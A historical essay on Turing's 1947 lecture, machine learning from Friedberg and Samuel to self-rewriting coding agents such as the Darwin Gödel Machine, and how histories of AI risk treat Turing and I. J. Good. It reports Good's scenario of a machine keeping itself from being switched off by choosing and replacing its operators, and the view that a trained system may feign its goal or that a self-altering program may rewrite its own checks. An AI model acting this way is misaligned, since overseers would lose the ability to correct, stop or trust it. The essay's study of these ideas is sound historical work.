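A learning method can do worse than chance because it stays close to what it has already tried. The Learner changed one instruction at a time, and most programs that differ by one instruction from a useless program are also useless. The Teacher gave a program that was one instruction short of success the same mark as a program that did nothing, so the marks did not show whether a change had brought the Learner closer to success. Scoring each instruction on its own was a further flaw, now called the credit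 assignment problem, because an instruction's value depends on the others. An instruction that fetches a digit is valuable if the next one uses the digit, and worthless if the next one overwrites it.

The Harvard Crimson's *Friedberg Finds Computer Shows Ability to 'Learn'* was a cheerful report in January 1958, but Friedberg told the paper, "I am not satisfied by the way it came about." He said he was about as close to his ultimate goal as the man who first saw paper stick to a comb was to discovering radio.

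In the second part of *A Learning Machine*, Friedberg, Dunham and North (1959) tried to improve the method and compared machines with and without the scoring of instructions. They concluded that scoring can help. This is a weak result, because even with the improvements and some useful instructions supplied at the start, the system remained slightly worse than chance. Several of the improvements also made the Learner take larger steps, which brings any such search closer to random drawing whether or not the scores are useful. Splitting a problem into parts and solving them in order of difficulty did work, but this success did not depend on the scoring.

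### Adjusting numbers instead

Arthur Samuel, also at IBM and using the same model of computer, got a program to learn draughts (checkers) well enough to beat him. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) reported that 8 to 10 hours of machine time were enough for a program to reach that level.

The program looked several moves ahead and gave each position it reached a score:

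score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₆x₁₆ + piece advantage

Each x measures a feature of the board, such as how freely the pieces can move, and each w is a weight, a number that sets how much the feature counts. The program used 16 features at a time, from a list of 38 that Samuel had written, and swapped out those that seemed not to matter. The program learned by finding good weights, but it did not change Samuel's instructions for calculating the score, searching the moves and adjusting the weights.

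Samuel's selection rule could work before a game ended. The program scored a position, and after the next exchange of moves it looked ahead and calculated a second score from later positions. The second score was usually more reliable because it was based on more of what would actually happen. If it was higher than the first, the features that had counted in the program's favour had probably carried too little weight, and those that had counted against it too much. The program then adjusted the weights, using a running record of how each feature had done. It got an estimate of the size and direction of its error at almost every move, whereas Friedberg's Learner got a single yes or no for 64 instructions.

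The program also used a coarser test, in which two copies of it played each other. Alpha changed its weights as it played, while Beta kept its weights fixed during each game. If Alpha won, Beta took over Alpha's weights. If Alpha lost too often, usually three times, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero to get it out of a dead end. In the first 28 games Alpha won 16 and lost 12, and its learning was erratic. After several repairs, it won 18, lost 4 and drew 6 of another 28. Samuel warned against a strict comparison of the two series, partly because a programming error had stopped Beta from adopting Alpha's weights for some of the second.

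Samuel fixed the weight for piece advantage (the number of pieces the program had compared with its opponent) himself instead of letting the program learn it. He described it as in effect one of the instructions defining the machine's task. He observed that if its sign were reversed, the program would learn, by the same procedure, to play better and better "give-away" draughts, in which a player tries to lose pieces.

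Adjusting the weights also could not add a feature that was missing from the list, only change how much each listed feature counted. Samuel wanted the program to invent its own features but knew of no satisfactory way to make it do so.

### Weights and instructions

Most machine learning since has followed Samuel in changing numbers under a fixed program. He set out the general recipe in a 1962 essay, which *Arthur Samuel and the ‘Frontier of Automation’* (2021) quotes: test the current weights automatically by how well they perform, and provide a mechanism that alters them to improve the performance. In a modern neural network, the training program calculates for each weight how fast the error would rise if the weight went up a little, and then moves the weight a small step the other way:

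w(new) = w − (step size) × (rate at which the error rises with w)

This works because a small change in a weight usually makes a small change in what the network does. But no instruction is halfway between "add" and "jump", and one wrong digit in an instruction can stop a program altogether.

Whether this counts as a machine altering its own instructions depends on what an instruction is. If it is a line of the program, neural networks do not fit Turing's words in the lecture, because training does not change the code that multiplies by a weight. They fit his letter to Ashby much better, because the machine it describes keeps the same construction while the remembered data describing its behaviour change. The P-type machine also has a fixed procedure, which consults a table that training fills in.

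The line between changing a program's numbers and changing its instructions depends partly on how the program is written. A programmer could write a weight of 7 into the code as "multiply by 7", and changing it to 8 would then alter an instruction. So weight training is the kind of learning Turing wanted, and he would probably have easily recognised it. But it uses only a small part of the freedom a stored program offers, because it changes the numbers but not the steps.

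### Programs that rewrite their own code

Recent systems allow that freedom again, but a language model chooses the changes instead of making them at random. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that edits its own source code. Such an agent combines a language model with ordinary software that gives the model tools, such as a file editor, and organises its work. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Zhang and colleagues regard such proofs as impossible in practice, so their system runs tests instead.

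The system keeps an archive of agents, which at first contains only one. In each round it picks a parent from the archive, favouring those with high scores and few offspring, though even low scorers always have some chance. The parent examines the records of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its code. The system tries the new agent on ten coding tasks, and on more if it does well. An agent enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

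This leniency helped in one run, where two agents in the line leading to the best agent scored lower than their parents, at rounds 4 and 56. Later agents in that line outscored every earlier agent. A rule that kept only improvements would have ended the line before then.

The tests came from two benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified consists of problems in real Python projects, and Polyglot consists of programming exercises in several languages. Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds on each, and reported these percentages of tasks solved:

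| Agent developed on | Tested on | First agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench, up to 200 tasks | 20.0 | 50.0 |
| Polyglot | Polyglot, 50 tasks | 14.0 | 38.0 |
| Polyglot | Polyglot, full benchmark | 14.2 | 30.7 |
| SWE-bench | Polyglot | 14.2 | 28.9 |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | 20.0 | 24.5 |

The language models dated from 2024 and early 2025, so the gains matter more than the absolute scores. The drop from 38.0 to 30.7 per cent on the full Polyglot benchmark shows a risk of selection by testing. When dozens of agents are tested on 50 tasks, the top scorer is likely to owe part of its score to luck. The first agent, which nobody had selected, scored about the same on both sets. The two tests on the other benchmark avoid this problem. One shows a large gain and the other a small one, so the improvement is real but does not always carry over well.

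Many of the changes were the sort a human programmer might make. The first agent could only view or replace whole files, but a later one could view chosen lines and replace specific text. Other changes made the agent attempt a task several times and use a language model to choose the best attempt.

Zhang and colleagues also ran two stripped-down versions of the system. In one, the original agent, rather than the improved ones, wrote all the modifications. Progress was good at first but soon tapered off. The other had no archive and always modified its latest working version, so a bad change hampered everything after it. The full system beat both on both benchmarks. The first comparison is more telling for self-modification because it suggests that the better agents were also better at making changes.

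The system changed its code but left the language model's weights fixed. Samuel had done the reverse, adjusting the numbers in a fixed program. The agents could not alter the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive, and people had chosen the benchmarks. A run on SWE-bench took about two weeks.

Later systems have altered different parts of this arrangement. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by measuring how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is, and Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools while working on a task. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), the Hyperagents system lets agents edit even the procedure they use to modify themselves.

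## How the lecture has been read in the history of AI risk

About a page before he discussed learning, Turing told the London Mathematical Society that the ACE would do the work of about 10,000 "computers", the people who then calculated by hand, and that large-scale hand computing would die out. The danger he saw in this was that the experts who programmed the machine would stop it from taking over their own work, not that machines would take control.

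### Masters and servants

Turing divided the people who would work with the ACE into its masters and its servants. The masters would plan its instruction tables, "thinking up deeper and deeper ways of using it". The servants would "take the place of limbs", feeding it cards when it called for them, repairing it and collecting its data.

Turing predicted that the calculator would in time take over the work of both its servants and its masters. Mechanical and electrical limbs and sense organs would replace the servants. For example, a device that followed a curve could take data straight from a graph, replacing the "girls" who read off the values and punched them on cards. The masters could be replaced because, as soon as a technique became "at all stereotyped", somebody could devise instruction tables that let the computer carry it out for itself.

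Turing said the masters might refuse to let this happen. They would then "surround the whole of their work with mystery" and make excuses in "well chosen gibberish" whenever anyone made "dangerous suggestions". He called this reaction "a very real danger". The suggestions would threaten only the masters' jobs. By "danger", Turing presumably meant that the masters would get their way and machines would then do less than they could.

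By this definition Turing was himself a master, because he and his small group at the NPL were the people planning instruction tables. He had also just told a room of mathematicians that the ACE would need a great number of them, so his joke was at least partly about himself and his audience.

### The talks of 1951 and Good's explosion

Turing first spoke publicly of machines taking control in 1951, in two talks for the BBC. In *Can Digital Computers Think?*, broadcast on 15 May, he said that a thinking machine might think more intelligently than people do, "and then where should we be?" Even if people could keep the machines subservient, perhaps by "turning off the power at strategic moments", he said they should feel greatly humbled as a species. He added that pigs or rats might in theory supersede us too, but that nobody worries about this because they have not grown much cleverer in all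 the time we have lived with them. He called the new danger "much closer" and said that if it came at all, it would almost certainly come within the next thousand years.

Turing wrote the other talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, for a discussion programme called The '51 Society. In it he assumed, for the sake of argument, that intelligent machines were possible. He said that once machines started thinking, they would probably soon "outstrip our feeble powers". They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. At some stage, therefore, "we should have to expect the machines to take control", as in Samuel Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872). Turing also returned to the masters he had discussed in 1947, this time as intellectuals who feared for their jobs. He now thought this fear was probably mistaken, since they would have plenty to do trying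 to keep their intelligence up to the machines' standard.

The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing at Bletchley Park, suggested a different way for machines to improve. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, a lecture for IBM dated 2 June 1959, he said that a good enough machine could be put to work "designing an even better machine". He said an "explosion" would then clearly occur, which might lead to a Utopia or to the extermination of the human race. The important thing, he said, would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings".

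In a 1965 paper, Good turned this into a short argument. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first such machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

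Good's machines pull ahead by designing their successors, rather than by learning and conversation as Turing's did in 1951. Good also went further on switching a machine off, which Turing had mentioned only in passing. In 1970 Good argued that a machine could keep itself from being switched off by recommending its own operators, seeing that they were well paid, and later replacing them with robots.

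### Where histories of AI risk begin

The lecture is missing from two histories that might have included it. Luke Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012) is a timeline of new ideas about AI as a possible catastrophe, from 1863 to 1993. It starts with Butler's essay calling for war to the death against machines, and it includes Turing's "take control" talk of 1951. The entry for 1947 is Jack Williamson's story *With Folded Hands*, in which machines ordered to serve people and guard them from harm interfere with every part of human life and lobotomise anyone who resists.

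Muehlhauser deliberately left out works that dealt only with whether AI is possible, and gave Turing's 1950 paper as an example. By that rule he was right to omit the lecture too, because its argument about learning concerns what machines could do and its passage on masters and servants concerns jobs. He commented below the timeline that such histories can reduce "unwarranted hero worship", which is a good reason not to read more into the lecture than Turing said.

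The other history, *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (2023) by John Burden and colleagues, quotes the 1950 paper, where Turing admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his views but defended conjecture as a guide to research. It then moves on to Good's 1965 paper. It does not discuss Turing's 1951 talks, although they have much more to do with risk than the 1950 paper.

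Histories of AI risk often start with I. J. Good. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* opens with Good's 1965 definition, and the essay *Should we be afraid of AI?* dates the fear of ultraintelligent machines to the 1960s. The fear is a century older if Samuel Butler's writing counts, and about a decade older if Turing's does. Turing's 1947 lecture was not published until 1986, so it can have had little influence on these early writers.

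Newspapers were already printing warnings of a machine takeover in the 1940s. Oxford University Press's *Alan Turing and evil Artificial Intelligence* (2018) collects examples from that decade and the early 1950s, including a warning that "the controlled monster" would become "the monster in control". Turing could also have known the idea from *Erewhon*, which his mother recalled he had been fond of since his teens. He could have raised it in the 1947 lecture but talked about jobs instead.

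### How serious Turing was

Turing's jokes have made these passages hard to interpret, and his readers have not all discussed the same passage. In his 1983 biography, Hodges read Turing's 1947 remark about "gibberish" as a reply to Sir Charles Darwin, Turing's director at the NPL. Darwin had written to The Times fourteen weeks before the lecture that the new machines would "in no way replace thought". Hodges considered Darwin's statements careful and responsible, and wrote that calling them gibberish "was not the most tactful policy".

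The timing supports Hodges, and so does the subject, because Darwin had drawn the same line between routine work and thought that Turing rejected. But Turing named nobody, and he was describing excuses that people might make in the future. Darwin was also not a master in Turing's sense, because he did not write instruction tables. Turing probably had Darwin in mind, but not only him.

Copeland used the phrase "comic-strip stuff" for Turing's 1951 talks, not the 1947 lecture. He found their picture of machines taking control hackneyed, but immediately added that it showed Turing's profound grasp of what a universal machine could do, at a time when the only computers were tiny. His evidence that the picture is hackneyed is its familiarity, which reflects 2004, when he was writing, more than 1951, and does not make the idea false.

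The philosopher Diane Proudfoot also discussed Turing's later remarks in *Mocking AI Panic* (2015), describing his response to fears of runaway AI as "gentle mockery" with "a serious edge". The comparison with pigs and rats is certainly funny, and Butler's novel is a satire. However, Proudfoot presents the comparison as Turing's answer to an outcry over his 1949 interview with The Times, though he made it two years later. She quotes his estimate of when such machines might arrive, but leaves out his reason for treating them differently from pigs and rats, and his remark that the danger was "certainly something which can give us anxiety".

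The article from Oxford University Press takes the mockery further and calls Turing "a voice of sanity" amid hysteria. It reports that he thought the prospect of machines superseding humans was "remote", but his words were "remote but not astronomically remote". It also treats his mention of *Erewhon* as a sign that his remark about pigs and rats was ironic, although the two come from different talks. The article accepts his 1952 forecast that no computer would pass his test for thinking for at least 100 years. In 2024, Gonçalves argued in *Passed the Turing Test* that machines had already done so.

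Gonçalves gives the 1947 passage much more weight than the others do. He points out that most of the human computers were women, and he considers Turing the only computer pioneer who saw that machines were about to replace them. In his view, Turing wanted automation to affect everyone equally, and feared that powerful people would obstruct intelligent machines to preserve their position. He sees Turing's irony as purposeful satire of intellectuals in authority, and believes Turing hoped learning machines would help spread power.

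The best evidence for this reading is that Turing kept mocking intellectuals. In 1948 he wrote that they were as unwilling as anyone to admit that mankind could have rivals in intelligence, and had "more to lose". He made a similar point in 1950, and in 1951 he described intellectuals as worried about their jobs. The satire is clear, but it is much less certain that he hoped machines would spread power, because he never said so and the hope has to be inferred from what he mocked. He predicted that the masters were liable to lose their jobs, but did not say who should own the machines or share in what they produced.

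### Improving at a task and improving at improving

A reader in 2026 might take Turing's self-altering tables for an early account of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system makes itself or its successors better at making further improvements. Burden and colleagues describe this as a feedback loop in which an AI works out what produces its own intelligence and develops a better AI that can do the same. The term now covers both agents that rewrite their own code, such as Hyperagents, and AI systems that do the research behind the next generation of models. Much of the debate is about whether each improvement makes the next one come sooner.

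A little arithmetic shows what is at stake. Suppose that each improvement makes the system s times as fast at finding the next one, but that the next one takes h times as much work to find. Then

time to the next improvement = time to the last one × h/s

Suppose the first improvement takes 10 weeks and each improvement makes work on the next 1.25 times as fast (s = 1.25). If each improvement requires the same amount of work (h = 1), the next ones take 8 weeks, 6.4 weeks and so on. The total never exceeds 50 weeks, however many improvements there are, which on paper is an explosion. If the work grows by a quarter each time (h = 1.25), every improvement takes 10 weeks. If it grows by half (h = 1.5), the next improvements take 12 weeks, then 14.4, and progress slows down.

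Turing's example does not determine the value of s. His machine might get the results people wanted "in a much more efficient manner", so it improves at its task. It could do this even if its procedure for altering its tables never improved, in which case s is 1 and there is no recursion.

Two other passages in the lecture come closer to describing a machine that gets better at improving itself. Turing explained that many instruction tables would share the same "subsidiary tables" for standard jobs such as interpolation. If the routine that alters the tables also used one of these, a faster version would speed up both the altering and the task. The machine would then be improving its ability to improve, though only slightly, because a standard job can only be sped up so far.

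A second passage concerns masters and servants. The masters program the machine, so a machine that took over their work would program itself, which is close to I. J. Good's idea of a machine that designs machines. But Turing expected machines to take over one technique at a time, after people had invented it and made it routine, whereas Good's intelligence explosion begins when machines do the inventing.

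Turing came nearer to the idea in 1951. The machine in *A Heretical Theory* keeps indexes of its past choices and their outcomes, and looks up similar situations when it has to choose again. If the records conflict, it follows a crude rule, such as taking the choice favoured by the most records. Turing supposed that, late in its education, the machine would investigate this rule too and might arrive at a much more sophisticated one. It would then be improving the way it learns from experience. He did not connect this with his prediction, a page later, that machines would outstrip us.

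### Machines that their users do not fully understand

The lecture supports a second modern concern much better, that people will no longer understand the machines they use. Turing presented the self-altering machine as the alternative to jobs that the user "fully understands". Even with ordinary programs, he expected trouble keeping track of what everyone was doing, and he joked that the ACE would need "efficient librarian types to keep us in order".

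Turing also wanted programs to check themselves. The ACE would frequently test relations that ought to hold, and if one failed, it would stop and display a word showing which one. Such a check can work even when nobody understands the program. For example, however the instructions for finding 1/a have changed, multiplying the answer by a should still give 1. But the check is also a set of instructions in the same memory, so a program free to alter its tables could alter the check too, a possibility Turing did not discuss.

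In 1950 Turing wrote that the teacher of a learning machine would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though the teacher could still partly predict its behaviour. A year later he compared giving a machine its orders to planting a seed, which grows whether or not the gardener understands germination. In *A Heretical Theory* he even proposed to forbid the machine's schoolmaster from knowing in detail how it worked, so that nobody could cheat by training it into a form planned in advance.

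Turing expected people to understand learning machines less well than ordinary ones, but he saw this as part of what made their intelligence genuine, not as a threat. Burden and colleagues draw the opposite lesson from modern systems. They argue that if nobody knows what a trained system is really doing, it may only be pretending to pursue the goal its trainers gave it, and may pursue a different one once it is in use.

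### Human standards and exact orders

Turing said that a machine needs contact with people to "adapt itself to their standards" as part of his plea for fair play in tests of intelligence. He was not proposing a way to make the machine safe, although the remark sounds like a call for alignment. Burden and colleagues define an AI system as aligned if it behaves according to the values of a particular person, institution or humanity as a whole.

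Turing came closer to the problem elsewhere in the lecture, when he said that the machine interprets whatever it is told "without any sense of humour or sense of proportion". He warned that unless people say exactly what they mean, "trouble is bound to result". The machines in Williamson's story of the same year cause this sort of trouble because they have no sense of proportion when carrying out an order to protect people.

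Turing, however, was talking about the language of instruction tables, and the trouble he expected was presumably a failed calculation. His remedy was an exact language, such as symbolic logic. An exact language does not help when the instruction itself is wrong. If Samuel had reversed one sign in his draughts program, for example, it would have followed its instructions perfectly and learned to lose its pieces.

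Turing's description of the self-altering machine contains one more hint of the problem. He said that "possibly" it might still be getting results of the type people wanted when they set it up, which leaves open that it might be getting results of some other type. He assumed that its calculations would still be worthwhile, and did not consider what its users should do if they were not.
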